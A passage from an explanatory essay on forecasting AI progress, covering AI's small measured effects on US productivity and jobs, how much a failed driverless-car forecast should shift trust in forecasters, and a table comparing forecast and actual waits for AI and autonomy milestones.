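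These figures measure the effect of building AI and of investors' enthusiasm for it, and leave out any work that AI does. Furman thinks AI is starting to raise productivity a little, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". In July 2026 he told 冯 that he expected annual growth in output per hour to rise from 1.5% to about 2.5%, not to the 10% some people in Silicon Valley hope for. Output per hour doubles in 28 years at 2.5% annual growth, and in just over seven at 10%.

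Federal Reserve economists also found small effects on jobs and productivity. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) reports that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. The economists finished most of their analysis in June, before that autumn's breakthroughs in mathematics.

The small effects on GDP and employment so far don't contradict most earlier forecasts. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters expected no large change in either by now. Small effects are also compatible with fast-growing AI revenue. Furman's figures imply a US GDP of about $34 trillion, so $100 billion of revenue would be only 0.3% of GDP even if every customer were American.

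Driverless cars also showed impressive abilities years before they had any visible effect on transport. But the economic data don't yet show whether firms are slow to adopt AI that already works, or whether the AI isn't reliable enough for most of their work. Furman leans towards the first explanation. He estimates that perhaps 10% of firms have learned to use AI well and gained a lot from it, and he thinks existing models could do far more than firms use them for.

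### How far should one failure move a forecaster?

Suppose one person gave robotaxis in ten cities by July 2023 a 60% chance, as Christiano did, and another gave it 30%. The first put 40% on the outcome that occurred and the second put 70% on it. The failure therefore shifts the odds towards the second person by

0.7 / 0.4 = 1.75

A listener who had trusted both equally should now put 64% of their trust in the second. If the same two people then give 60% and 30% for an AI milestone, the listener's own estimate should be about 41%, instead of the 45% that equal trust would give. Even this small change assumes that judgment about cars carries over fully to AI.

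A failed forecast counts much more against a forecaster who was confident. If Musk's "for sure" about a million robotaxis meant 95%, he gave failure a 5% chance. Someone who put the robotaxis at 30% gave failure a 70% chance, so the outcome favours that person's forecast over Musk's by 14 to 1. The history of driverless cars is therefore a strong reason to distrust Musk's dates but a weak reason to distrust a forecaster who gave 60%.

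Christiano called his update small for similar reasons. An event with even odds often fails to happen, and the sceptics he had bet against had even less reason to be surprised. Over the same seven years, he had made many predictions about AI and missed about as often in each direction. AI progress has since changed his forecast far more than self-driving cars did.

By the same calculation, each of the four AI outcomes in the tournament favours the experts over the more sceptical superforecasters, by between 2.2 and 3.7 to 1. Each is stronger evidence than the lost car bet. Together they are weaker evidence than the roughly 65 to 1 that multiplying them would give, because they all reflect the same improvement in language models.

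The tournament questions were about abilities and the car bet was about a public service, so this evidence doesn't cancel out the evidence from cars. A forecaster can reasonably conclude from both that AI's abilities will improve sooner than sceptics think and that services built on them will spread later than enthusiasts think.

### Choosing the cases to compare

Starting from driverless cars means choosing a case in which prominent people were too optimistic. Other AI milestones came early. In March 2016, a month before Christiano gave a 60% chance to driverless cars in ten cities, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, about a decade sooner than many experts had expected.

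The statistician Nate Silver predicted that AI would match the best human forecasters in 10 to 15 years, while the economist Tyler Cowen predicted one to two, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*. Cowen was much closer, since by July 2026 several models were statistically level with superforecasters on the institute's test (Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in a separate contest that summer, ten professionals beat the best team of bots by a negligible margin, though four of the professionals outscored every individual bot.

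Pace is the forecast wait divided by the actual wait, which puts early and late cases on one scale. A pace of 50% means the event took twice as long as forecast.

| Forecast | Forecast wait | Actual wait | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, December 2015: complete autonomy | 2 years | Over 10 years | Below 20% |
| Company leaders on AI, by Todd's rule | 6 months | 6 to 18 months | 33–100% |
| Christiano, April 2016: ten cities | 7.3 years | 10.3 years | 70% |
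| Todd, August 2025: near-perfect score on FrontierMath | At least 4 years | About 1 year | At least 400% |
| AI researchers, December 2024: a major maths problem | About 29 years | Under 2 years | About 1,700% |

Averaging these rows would be meaningless because they are only a handful of striking cases. Christiano's row also makes his forecast look slightly more accurate than it was, since a 60% chance by July 2023 means he expected the event a little earlier.

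Famous failed forecasts are easy to find among both optimists and skeptics. *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, by the blogger Noah Smith (2026), quotes the economist Paul Krugman's 1998 forecast that the internet would affect the economy no more than the fax machine had. A forecaster guided only by that case would believe almost any promise about AI.

It is fairer to judge forecasters on a whole set of questions fixed before the answers were known. In 2016, at the height of the excitement about driverless cars, 352 AI experts estimated when AI would reach a long list of milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* later scored the forecasts for 12 of these milestones and found that six were too early and six too late. The experts as a group therefore showed no consistent bias towards optimism.
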